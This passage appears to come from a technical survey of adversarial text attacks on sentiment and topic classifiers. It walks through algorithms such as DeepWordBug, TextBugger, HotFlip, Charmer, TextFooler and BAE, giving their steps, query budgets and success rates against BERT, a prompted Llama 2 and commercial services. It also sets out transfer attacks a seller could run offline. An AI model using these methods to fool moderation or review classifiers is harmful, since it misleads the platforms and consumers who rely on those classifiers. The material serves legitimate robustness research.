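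With 30% word dropout, the nine models kept 63% to 65% of their scores, a range of two points. With 10% character noise, the range was twelve points. The amount of noise does not explain why the models differed so much under character noise, since they all received the same amount. Heavier damage alone does not explain the wider range either, because character noise lowered scores by a similar amount to word dropout or somewhat more. Among models with the same tokenizer, the variation under character noise was about half as large.

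Tao and colleagues also further trained three subword models and CANINE, which reads characters, in the same way. With 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four handled missing words about equally well. CANINE's original training and design also differ from the others', so its tokenizer may not be the only reason for its advantage. Still, the overall evidence suggests that the dose of corruption explains much of the average gap between character noise and word dropout, and that tokenization explains much of the variation between models.

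### From similarity to sentiment

Neither sentence similarity nor next-token probabilities measure sentiment accuracy, and a typo can move a review's vector a long way without changing the label.

In a smaller experiment, Tao and colleagues trained two language models from the Qwen2.5 family on clean text and tested them on critics' sentences from SST-2.

| Characters replaced | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
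|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 91% |
| 5% | 85% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% | 83% |
| 15% | 81% | 77% |
| 20% | 71% | 71% |
| 30% | 57% | 55% |

The smaller model's rise between 10% and 15% suggests that these figures are uncertain by at least a couple of points.

At a 10% typo rate, the classifiers kept 88% to 91% of their clean accuracy, while the embedding models kept only 51% to 63% of theirs on sentence similarity. Part of the reason is that guessing between two equally common labels is right half the time. A classifier that starts at 90% accuracy would still keep 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 of it by guessing, so A is about 0.44 instead of 1. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the two classifiers kept 73% and 80%, still more than the embedding models. The decay rates for similarity therefore overstate how quickly typos change sentiment labels.

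### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Existing models differ in design and training data as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models with the same design, sources of training text and starting values, but with tokenizers taken from 14 existing models. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary.

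The models were tested on easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and on altered versions written by people. The table shows the relative loss for English questions, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy on the original questions. The names in the table refer only to the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Typos | Wrong keys | Deleted letters | Spelling mistakes | Homoglyphs |
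|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 17% | 19% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8% | 22% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 8% | 12% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 24% | 13% | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 10% | 15% | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| Average of all 14 | | 15% | 18% | 13% | 14% | 11% |

The loss from typos ranged from 8% to 24% across tokenizers, but their ranking changes from column to column. Comma's tokenizer did best with wrong keys but was among the worst with typos. Chance probably explains some of this. The English part of the test has 1,180 questions and 42 kinds of change, or about 28 questions per kind, so one wrong answer can move a figure by three or four points.

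Reading bytes helped with deleted letters and spelling mistakes, but not with typos or wrong keys. However, the byte model was at a disadvantage because it trained on 100 gigabytes of text, while some others trained on more than 450. All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte is a very small token.

TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy across the five-language benchmark. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because the tokenizer tends to split a word the same way regardless of capitals and spaces. But the model using it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, at 76%, compared with 80% to 88% for the others. A model that answers only the easiest questions correctly may lose less accuracy when those questions are misspelled.

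A larger model did not help much. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

Decorative Unicode letters, such as circled or double-struck ones, caused the largest losses, reducing the models' accuracy by an average of 59%. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 9% because this tokenizer converts most such letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. It does not convert a Cyrillic "е" to a Latin "e", because Unicode treats them as separate letters rather than two styles of the same one.

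## Finding the character edits that change a prediction

An attacker who can query the classifier can find edits that change the label more reliably than a program that misspells words at random, which is as likely to pick "after" in the battery review as "Terrible". In most searches for adversarial character edits, the attacker ranks the words by importance, then edits them in that order until the label changes.

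### Ranking the words

A word's importance is the amount by which the classifier's confidence in its original label falls when the attacker removes the word. If F(x) is that confidence for the review x, then

importance of w = F(x) − F(x without w).

In an invented example, a classifier labels "Terrible battery, died after two days" negative with a confidence of 0.97. Removing "Terrible" lowers the confidence to 0.61, so that word's importance is 0.36. Removing "died" instead lowers it to 0.78, so its importance is 0.19. If the other four words are less important, the attacker edits "Terrible" first and "died" second.

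For a word-vocabulary network, misspelling a word is much like removing it. "Terible battery, died after two days" would still be labeled negative, with a confidence of about 0.61. If the two effects add up, misspelling "died" as well would lower the confidence to 0.97 − 0.36 − 0.19 = 0.42 and change the label to positive. But both words signal a complaint, so "died" may matter more once "Terrible" is gone. An attacker who ranks the words only once can't account for this.

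The ranking takes seven queries for this review, one for the original and one for each version with a word removed. It also needs confidence scores, because the label would probably be "negative" all seven times. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts two older attacks to chatbots by replacing softmax probabilities with the confidence stated in the chatbot's reply.

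Removing each word in turn takes one query per word, so long reviews need many queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compares this method with one that repeatedly halves the text. The attacker removes each half in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more, and splits that half again until one word is left. For the battery review, halving takes four to six queries and finds only one word, whereas removing each word in turn takes six and ranks them all.

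Belde and colleagues found that halving did not save queries even on IMDB's long film reviews. Successful attacks on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, took an average of 484 queries with halving and 425 with word-by-word ranking. The best method, which found the most important sentence before looking for words, took 362. These attacks replaced words with synonyms instead of misspelling them, but the ranking step is the same. The team also found that plain word-by-word ranking suits short texts better.

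### Thirty edits in a product review

Gao and colleagues built the two steps into a program called DeepWordBug and tried four ways of scoring words. The table shows how each one scores "died".

| Score | Calculation for "died" |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | F(Terrible battery, died after two days) − F(Terrible battery, *unknown* after two days) |
| Head | F(Terrible battery, died) − F(Terrible battery) |
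| Tail | F(died after two days) − F(after two days) |
| Combined | Head score + λ × tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker sets |

The head score suits networks that read words in order, because a single pass through the review scores every word. But "Terrible" may already have pushed the confidence close to its maximum before the network reaches "died". The tail score avoids this problem by leaving out everything before "died".

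The next table shows accuracy (%) on Amazon Review Polarity when the attacker could make up to 30 single-character edits per review. The character network is the one Zhang and colleagues designed.

| How the attacker chose what to edit | Word-based LSTM | Character network |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| At random | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Size of the gradient | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| Head score | 58.5 | 91.6 |
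| Tail score | 42.6 | 70.9 |
| Replace-1 score | 40.7 | 46.4 |
| Combined score | 36.2 | 73.5 |

Against the character network, the attacker scored and replaced single characters instead of words. The head score was almost useless for this network, probably because it does not process text in order and one character adds little to the text before it. Replace-1 worked well on both networks.

DeepWordBug changes one letter per word in the LSTM's input, so a limit of 30 edits lets it alter 36% of the words in an average review and every word in a review of 30 words or fewer. Against the character network, 30 edits change less than 5% of about 657 characters. DeepWordBug keeps editing until it reaches the limit, without checking whether the label has already changed, so the accuracy figures don't show how many edits were needed to change it.

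DeepWordBug's second step makes a single character edit at a random place in the word. In tests on news texts, the type of edit made little difference to the LSTM, because it treated nearly every misspelling as "unknown". But swaps were less effective under the same edit limit, because each swap counts as two edits. Enlarging the network's dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words had little effect either.

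Gao and colleagues argue that a misspelling rarely produces another real word, since there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings but a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. The argument is weaker for short words. There are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings, and changing one letter of "bad" can produce "bid", "bag" or "sad".

### Choosing the best of several edits

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) made the second step more selective. Its program, also called TextBugger, tests up to five altered versions of each important word on the classifier and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The table shows its rules applied to the battery review, with near-synonyms chosen for illustration.

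| Edit | "Terrible" | "died" |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space (words under six letters) | not allowed | di ed |
| Delete an inner letter | Terible | did |
| Swap two inner letters (words over four letters) | Terirble | not allowed |
| Use a lookalike character or a neighbouring key | Terrib1e | d1ed |
| Use a word with a similar vector | Horrible | perished |

In a black-box attack on a one-sentence review, TextBugger ranks the words by removing them one at a time. If the review has more than one sentence, TextBugger first classifies each sentence separately. It sets aside sentences whose label differs from the review's, then begins ranking words in the remaining sentence that the classifier labeled with the highest confidence.

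TextBugger stops when the label changes. It stops without success if the similarity between the original and the altered text falls to 0.8 or below. A separate model produces a vector for each text, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

Li and colleagues tested the program on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which averaged 32 words by their count. For comparison, they also edited 10% of the words, chosen at random. All figures in the table are percentages.

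| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Success of random edits | Success of TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 2.1 | 92.7 | 6.1 |
| Kim's network | 78.1 | 1.5 | 85.1 | 9.8 |
| LSTM | 80.1 | 1.8 | 80.2 | 10.2 |
| fastText | 89.5 | not tested | 65.5 | 3.9 |
| Amazon's service | 73.9 | not tested | 95.7 | 4.8 |
| Microsoft's service | 67.5 | not tested | 96.8 | 4.2 |

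The first three rows give the fairest comparison between random and targeted edits, because both were tested on the same classifiers. Random edits succeeded about 2% of the time, while TextBugger succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and changed at most slightly more words. TextBugger ranked words by gradient in those three rows but had only black-box access in the others.

fastText is a classifier from Facebook, and the version in the table was trained on Amazon Review Polarity. TextBugger needed to change only one or two words per snippet to fool it (3.9% of 32 words is 1.2). If the success rates count only snippets that were first classified correctly, as is usual, fastText's accuracy under attack was about 31%, and that of Amazon's service was about 3%.

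fastText was the most accurate of the ten outside classifiers on unaltered snippets and the hardest to fool. Less accurate services may be easier to fool because they give many snippets a confidence close to the threshold, where a small change flips the label. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which said they would fix them in the next version, so the results describe only the services as they were in 2018.

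DeepWordBug did worse on the same snippets, with success rates of 37.0% against fastText and 69.1% against Amazon's service, although it changed 10% of the words. Picking the best edit probably explains much of TextBugger's advantage, but TextBugger can also replace whole words, so its success rates don't come from character edits alone.

### Estimating the effect of every edit at once

Trying every single-character replacement in the battery review would take 37 × 69 = 2,553 queries, because each of its 37 characters can be replaced with any of the 69 others in the alphabet of Zhang and colleagues' network. The white-box attack in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all these replacements by running the network once and calculating its gradient once.

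Their method uses the way a character network represents text. Each position in the review is a list of 70 numbers, one for each character in the alphabet. All of them are 0 except for a 1 that marks the character in that position. Replacing the "b" in "Terrible" with a "p" changes the entry for "b" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "p" from 0 to 1. The gradient shows how fast the loss J, a measure of the network's error, changes with each entry. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

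ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(p) − ∂J/∂x(b),

where x(p) and x(b) are the two entries. The attacker calculates this difference for every position and every letter and picks the largest.

Suppose the gradient is 0.5 for "p" and −0.2 for "b" (again, invented numbers). The estimated rise in the loss is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. The loss is −ln of the confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.97 corresponds to a loss of 0.03. A rise to 0.73 would lower the confidence to e^(−0.73) = 0.48, just enough to change the label. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, so the attacker has to run the altered review through the network to check the result.

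Inserting or deleting a letter shifts the rest of the word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a series of replacements. They scale down the estimate so that an edit doesn't rank highly just because it moves many letters. To find several edits that work well together, they use a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one.

Gao and colleagues concluded from tests that the gradient is a poor guide to a word's importance. But they ranked words only by the size of the gradient, which measures sensitivity to a tiny change in the word's vector, whereas turning "Terrible" into "unknown" is a large change in a particular direction. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead estimate the effect of a specific edit.

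HotFlip tested character edits on news articles sorted into four topics, not on reviews. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made a character-based network mislabel 98% of the articles the network had classified correctly. It needed to change an average of 4.2% of the characters, which would be one or two characters in the battery review. Even when the wrong label had to have a confidence of at least 0.9, the beam search succeeded more than 90% of the time. Random character changes did much worse.

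Character models have an advantage under random noise, but they may cope well with ordinary typos and still be easy to attack. A character network can build a vector for any string, including a misspelling, which usually helps. But a chosen edit can move the vector close to that of an unrelated word. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' network, the nearest word to "loral" (from "local") was "moral", and the nearest to "pas!t" (from "past") was "pasturing".

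### Typos in the words BERT relies on

*Adv-BERT* applies a gradient ranking to a subword model. The program calculates the gradient of the loss for each word piece and selects the word containing the piece with the largest gradient. It then tries several plausible typos in that word, such as a neighbouring key or a common misspelling, and keeps the most harmful one. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its typo limit.

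The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent on sentences from the two-label version of SST. The program edited the words with the largest gradients, the words with the smallest gradients, or random words.

| Typos allowed | Largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0* | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
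| 7 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

*\* The paper also gives 70.3.*

Ten typos in low-gradient words lowered BERT's accuracy by 9 points, while a single typo in a high-gradient word lowered it by more than twice as much. Many typos in real reviews must fall in low-gradient words and do little harm.

In the "random word" column, the program picked the word at random but still chose the typo by its effect on BERT, so the typos were not random noise. Accuracy could fall to 39.3%, well below the 50% or so that guessing would give, because an attacker who sees the output can keep adding typos until the answer is wrong. The loss of 6.8 points from one typo in a random word is therefore probably larger than the loss from one accidental typo.

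Editing the high-gradient words stopped working at 53.0%. The program kept editing words it had already misspelled, while the random method moved on to new ones. *Adv-BERT* recommends mixing the two methods, which suggests a gradient ranking is most useful for the first few edits.

*Adv-BERT* also tests whether people notice the typos. Ten people looked at each of 100 sentences for up to three seconds. When the program could make up to five typos, people noticed errors in an average of 19 sentences if the typos were in high-gradient words and 41 if they were in low-gradient words. The paper attributes the difference to low-gradient words often being very common, so a typo in one, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", looks odd at once.

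However, the program stops as soon as the label changes, so the sentences with edits to high-gradient words probably contained fewer typos. With at most one typo, the averages were much closer, at 16 and 20.

### Searching every position

All these attacks except HotFlip choose a word first and then look for an edit inside it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, a black-box program that ranks positions in the text instead. The positions are every character and every gap where a character could be inserted. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 of them, so the battery review has 75.

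Charmer inserts a space at each position in turn, or deletes the space already there, and measures how much closer the classifier comes to the wrong label. It then tries deletion and every character in the alphabet at the 20 most sensitive positions, and keeps the most harmful edit. If the label has not changed, Charmer tests all the positions again, because an edit can change how much the rest of the text matters. In the tests on short texts, it could make up to ten edits.

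With a 70-character alphabet, one round on the battery review takes 75 + 20 × 71 = 1,495 queries. Trying every character in every position would take 75 × 71 = 5,325, and trying every pair of edits would take tens of millions. A faster version keeps only the most sensitive position and takes 75 + 71 = 146 queries per edit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used critics' sentences from SST-2 to compare Charmer with the older attacks. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter large language model from 2023 that they prompted to classify the sentences. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average edit distance.

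| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100%, 1.5 | 99.5%, 1.8 | not tested |
| Charmer, fast version | 100%, 1.7 | 99.4%, 2.3 | 95.5%, 2.6 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4%, 3.7 | 84.3%, 4.6 | 50.8%, 5.2 |
| TextBugger | 68.5%, 6.0 | 61.1%, 6.9 | 41.9%, 9.0 |

TextBugger's success rate is lower than DeepWordBug's here, although it was higher in Li and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is TextBugger's minimum similarity requirement, which makes it stop on some sentences where DeepWordBug continues. In the attacks on BERT, TextBugger's altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for DeepWordBug's.

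With a single edit, Charmer changed BERT's label for 64% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly, lowering its accuracy from 92.4% to about 33%. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo in a high-gradient word left BERT's accuracy at 69% or 70%. The two BERT classifiers were trained separately, so the comparison is rough. Charmer also has far more edits to choose from, because it can put any character that occurs in the dataset anywhere in the sentence, while *Adv-BERT* allows only plausible typos.

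Charmer allows one-character edits that turn one real word into another, which can change what a sentence means. Deleting one letter turns "never" into "ever", and replacing one turns "not" into "now". Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that produced a non-word. A high success rate for Charmer may therefore include edits that changed the sentence's correct label.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer with stricter limits. It could not edit the first or last character of a word, any word of fewer than four characters, or the same word twice, and it could use only lowercase English letters. These limits rule out the edits that produce "ever" and "now". Charmer still fooled BERT on 96.7% of the sentences, with an average edit distance of 1.9. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on unusual symbols or on changing words like "not".

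The main practical obstacle is the number of queries. Charmer took only 1.3 seconds per sentence to attack BERT on a fast graphics processor, but a seller attacking a commercial service would have to submit hundreds or thousands of versions of one short review, and such services often limit free use. DeepWordBug needs only seven queries to rank the words in the battery review.

### When the attacker chooses only the word

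Charmer and TextBugger choose both where to edit a review and what edit to make, so their results do not show how much each choice contributes. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026) kept the type of edit nearly fixed in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*. They attacked a BERT classifier of Arabic book reviews, which they had shortened to about 33 words on average. They ranked the words with DeepWordBug's combined score, then introduced a common Arabic spelling mistake into the top ones, either replacing a letter with one that sounds similar or adding the letter alif to the end of the word.

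| Edit | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | |
| One spelling mistake in a random word | 72.9% | 1.2 |
| One spelling mistake in the top-ranked word | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| One lookalike letter | 69.8% | 4.3 |
| Spelling mistakes in the top two words | 70.9% | 3.2 |
| Spelling mistakes in the top five words | 69.2% | 4.9 |

Using a ranking to choose which word to edit nearly doubled the damage, but it was still small. Substituting one lookalike letter, a method from an older attack on Arabic text, did almost as much damage as five spelling mistakes, so the type of edit mattered at least as much as the ranking. People noticed the lookalike letters slightly more often, in 52% of the altered reviews compared with 44% for the spelling mistakes.

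These losses are far smaller than those in *Adv-BERT*, where the program tried several typos and kept the most damaging one. The classifiers also differ greatly. Laatyaoui and Saber started from an English version of BERT, which probably explains its low accuracy on unaltered Arabic reviews. The model's vocabulary contains few Arabic words, so it may split even correctly spelled ones into small pieces, and altering a letter would then change less of the input.

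### Edits that carry over to other classifiers

An attacker who can make only a few queries to the target classifier can search for edits on another classifier and submit only the result. Laatyaoui and Saber found 696 altered reviews that fooled their own classifier with a single edit. Of these, 219 (31%) also fooled a classifier based on AraBERT, a version of BERT for Arabic.

Li and colleagues tried the same with film snippets. They ran TextBugger on three classifiers of their own and submitted the successful texts to fastText and four commercial services. Depending on the pair of classifiers, between 17% and 40% of the texts also fooled the second one. A direct attack succeeds much more often, but a seller could prepare many altered reviews on their own computer without any confidence scores from the target.

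## Replacing words with near-synonyms

A word substitution does not introduce a spelling mistake. If an attacker changes the battery review to "Dreadful battery, perished after two days", a spelling checker finds nothing to correct. For this reason, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) ruled out misspellings in the attack they describe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

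Replacing a word with a near-synonym can affect a classifier even when the tokenizer processes the new word normally. The classifier learns from labelled reviews how strongly each word indicates a complaint, and it may give "terrible" and "dreadful" different weights.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes a film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". An LSTM labelled the review negative with 78% confidence. The paper's program changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, and replaced two less important words. The LSTM then labelled the review positive with 60% confidence, although "horrific acting" is still a criticism.

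A substitution attack has three parts: a source of candidate words, constraints that reject unsuitable candidates, and a search that decides which words to replace and in what order. TextAttack, a toolkit that reimplements published attacks, uses a separate module for each part of Ren and colleagues' method. Because the parts are interchangeable, looser constraints rather than a better search may explain a new attack's higher success rate.

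### TextFooler step by step

Jin and colleagues called their attack TextFooler, and researchers still use it as a yardstick. It works as follows:

1. TextFooler measures each word's importance by deleting it. If the deletion changes the label, the score is the usual fall in confidence plus the rise for the new label. With two labels the fall and the rise are equal, so such a word counts double.
2. It ranks the words by this score and skips very common ones such as "the" and "when".
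3. For the top word, it collects up to 50 candidates whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the word's own. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because they occur in similar sentences. TextFooler uses vectors specially tuned for finding synonyms.
4. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech, so an adjective can only replace an adjective.
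5. It puts each remaining candidate into the review and measures the result's similarity to the original, as TextBugger does. Candidates below a minimum similarity drop out.
6. If any candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the review most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Suppose that "Dreadful" lowers the confidence for the battery review from 0.97 to 0.62, and that no other candidate lowers it further. TextFooler keeps "Dreadful" and then tries replacements for "died". If "perished" and "expired" both bring the confidence below 0.5, it uses the one that leaves the review closer to the original.

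The search is greedy, so it never revisits an earlier choice. Step 5 is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues' text describes comparing each version with the original review, but their pseudocode compares it with the version before the latest swap, which would let the meaning drift a little with each swap.

The table shows the results on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which averaged 20 words by Jin and colleagues' count.

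| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's network | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |

For BERT, 16.7% of 20 words is between three and four words per snippet.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words at random and kept the same rules for candidate replacements, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. That is a drop of about 18 points, and choosing words by rank lowered accuracy by another 57.

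Removing TextFooler's similarity filter made the attack stronger and its output worse. BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries and changed fewer words. In the phrase "melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the filter and to "mise" without it. Jin and colleagues found the similarity score more stable for texts of more than ten words, so the filter may not work very well on a six-word review.

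### Dictionaries and language models as sources of synonyms

Ren and colleagues take their candidate synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary that groups English words by meaning. Their attack, PWWS, also replaces names with other names of the same type, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts with other labels. In a product review, this could swap one brand for another, which might not change the sentiment but would change what the review is about.

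PWWS orders its replacements differently from TextFooler. It calculates each word's saliency, which is DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score under another name. It then finds the synonym that lowers the confidence most, and scores the word as

H = softmax(saliency) × fall in confidence with the best synonym.

The softmax turns the saliencies into weights, so a word ranks highly only if it matters to the classifier's prediction and has a damaging synonym.

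Suppose "Terrible" has a saliency of 0.36, "died" has 0.19 and the other four words have 0.02 each. The weights are 0.21 for "Terrible" and 0.18 for "died". If the best synonym for "Terrible" lowers the confidence by 0.05 and the best one for "died" lowers it by 0.15, the scores are 0.011 and 0.027. PWWS would replace "died" first, whereas TextFooler would start with "Terrible". When all the saliencies are between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest, so the drop in confidence from the synonym often decides the order.

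Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB's long film reviews. It lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.6% to 5.5% while changing 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone lowered accuracy to a similar level, 9.6%, but changed 14.4% of the words. But PWWS must query the classifier with every synonym of every word before it replaces anything.

A dictionary lists a word's synonyms without regard to the sentence around it. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a word-by-word method might replace "poor" with "broke". The BAE attack instead hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap, which BERT was pretrained to do. BERT's suggestions fit the grammar, but they may reverse the opinion. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good". BAE relies on a part-of-speech filter and a minimum sentence similarity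 of 0.8 to remove such candidates.

BAE can also insert new words next to important ones. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a BERT classifier.

| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 95 | 85.3 |
| TextFooler | 30 | 27 | 30.7 |
| BAE, replacing words | 36 | 31 | 44.1 |
| BAE, inserting words | 20 | 25 | 32.1 |
| BAE, replacing or inserting | 11 | 16 | 20.3 |
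| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 14 | 12 | 19.2 |

The Amazon and Yelp figures are all whole percentages, which suggests that each set had only about 100 test reviews. With so few, a figure of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the table doesn't show whether TextFooler's or BAE's replacements lowered accuracy more on these reviews. On an LSTM, BAE's replacements lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews from 88% to 21%, and TextFooler's lowered it to 31%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions work less well on a BERT classifier because the two models have so much in common.

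TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film snippets to 30.7% here, but to 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' own test. The similarity threshold is a likely reason, because Jin and colleagues' altered snippets had an average similarity to the originals of 0.65, and many would have failed the minimum of 0.8 used here.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving that word in the sentence. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit the gap equally well. Keeping the word in tends to produce suggestions closer to it, and a single run produces suggestions for the whole review. For sentiment tasks, the method also uses a synonym dictionary to remove opposites.

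On Yelp reviews, which averaged 157 words, BERT-Attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%. It changed 4.1% of the words and queried the classifier 273 times per review. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 6.6%, but changed three times as many words and needed 743 queries.

### Synonyms that lose the sentiment

Replacing "terrible" with "horrible" in "Terrible battery, died after two days" preserves the complaint, but replacing it with "formidable" changes the meaning. "Formidable" is a reasonable substitute when "terrible" means "inspiring fear", as in "a terrible storm", but it is praise when applied to a battery. The review with "formidable" sounds sarcastic or confused, and a classifier that labels it positive has arguably not made a mistake.

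The usual filters can miss this substitution. Both words are correctly spelled adjectives, and "formidable" is not the opposite of "terrible". The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so sentence similarity stays high. Jin and colleagues list confused word senses among TextFooler's typical errors. In one of their examples, which is not a review, TextFooler replaces "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another.

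Substitutions in published review examples also change the meaning, but less severely. PWWS fooled an LSTM by changing "funny" to "laughable" in an enthusiastic film review. BAE changed "great" to "decent" in a Yelp review that said "Our server was great", which weakened the praise. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compares how three attacks replaced "best" in the phrase "the best oliver stone flick". An attack based on word vectors replaced it with "higher", and one based on dictionary synonyms used "respectable". The third, based on sememes (small units of meaning that words can share), used "bestest". Only "bestest" keeps the full strength of the praise, but it is nonstandard English.

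The success rate of a substitution attack counts both reviews that the classifier misclassified and reviews whose meaning the attacker changed. The proportion of each depends on the attack's constraints, so success rates from attacks with different constraints are hard to compare.

### Searching combinations of words

A greedy search can miss replacements that work only in combination. Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and improves it over several generations.

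Their program starts with 60 copies of the review and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms. It finds the eight words with the nearest vectors, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and chooses the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. If no copy gets the wrong label, the program creates a new generation. It picks pairs of parents at random, favouring copies closest to the wrong label, and builds each child by taking each word from one parent or the other at random. It then changes one more word in the child. The best copy carries over unchanged, and the search ends after 20 generations.

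On IMDB reviews, the genetic attack fooled an LSTM 97% of the time while changing at most 20% of the words. A greedy version that repeated the single-word step without a population succeeded 52% of the time and changed more words. The genetic attack is effective but it needs many queries. In Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison on Yelp, it used 6,137 per review and still left BERT with an accuracy of 31%.

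*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) revived the idea with a program called GAversary. It hides a word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap, and takes the words nearest to that vector as candidates. It has no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity. The table compares it with BAE and with A2T, a faster gradient-based attack, on a BERT classifier of Rotten Tomatoes snippets. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered snippets was 84.2%.

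| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but it also changed the most words, about four per snippet instead of two or three. Singh and colleagues did not include TextFooler, which had lowered another BERT classifier to 11.5% accuracy on the same kind of text in 2019 while changing fewer words. Some of GAversary's replacements are good, such as "crying" for "tears", where BAE chose "greed", but others are ungrammatical, such as "cascade over per screen". The results don't establish that the genetic search itself is better, because the missing filters also make the task easier.

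### When one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks replace only one word, even when the attack program could have replaced more. On Rotten Tomatoes snippets, 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 67% of BAE's replaced only one word.

They then measured how easily each word in BERT's vocabulary can change a label. For a word w, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces the word in at least one position. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is

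ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary had four words, with κ values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.2 and ρ would be 0.8.

For BERT on film snippets, ρ was 83.8%, so an average word could flip the labels of about 16% of the texts. The strongest 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, could flip as many as 49%. Chandler (2025) says in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* that these words cause almost half of all label changes, but the study's 49% is a share of texts.

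A low ρ doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is faulty. Because ρ ignores meaning, it also counts the change from "Terrible battery" to "Wonderful battery", where a good classifier may be right to change its answer. ρ is more useful for comparing classifiers on the same texts than for measuring error.

Trying every word in every position took 115 hours on a graphics processor, so Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues also developed a faster method. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to predict which replacements will change the label, then checks only the most promising ones.

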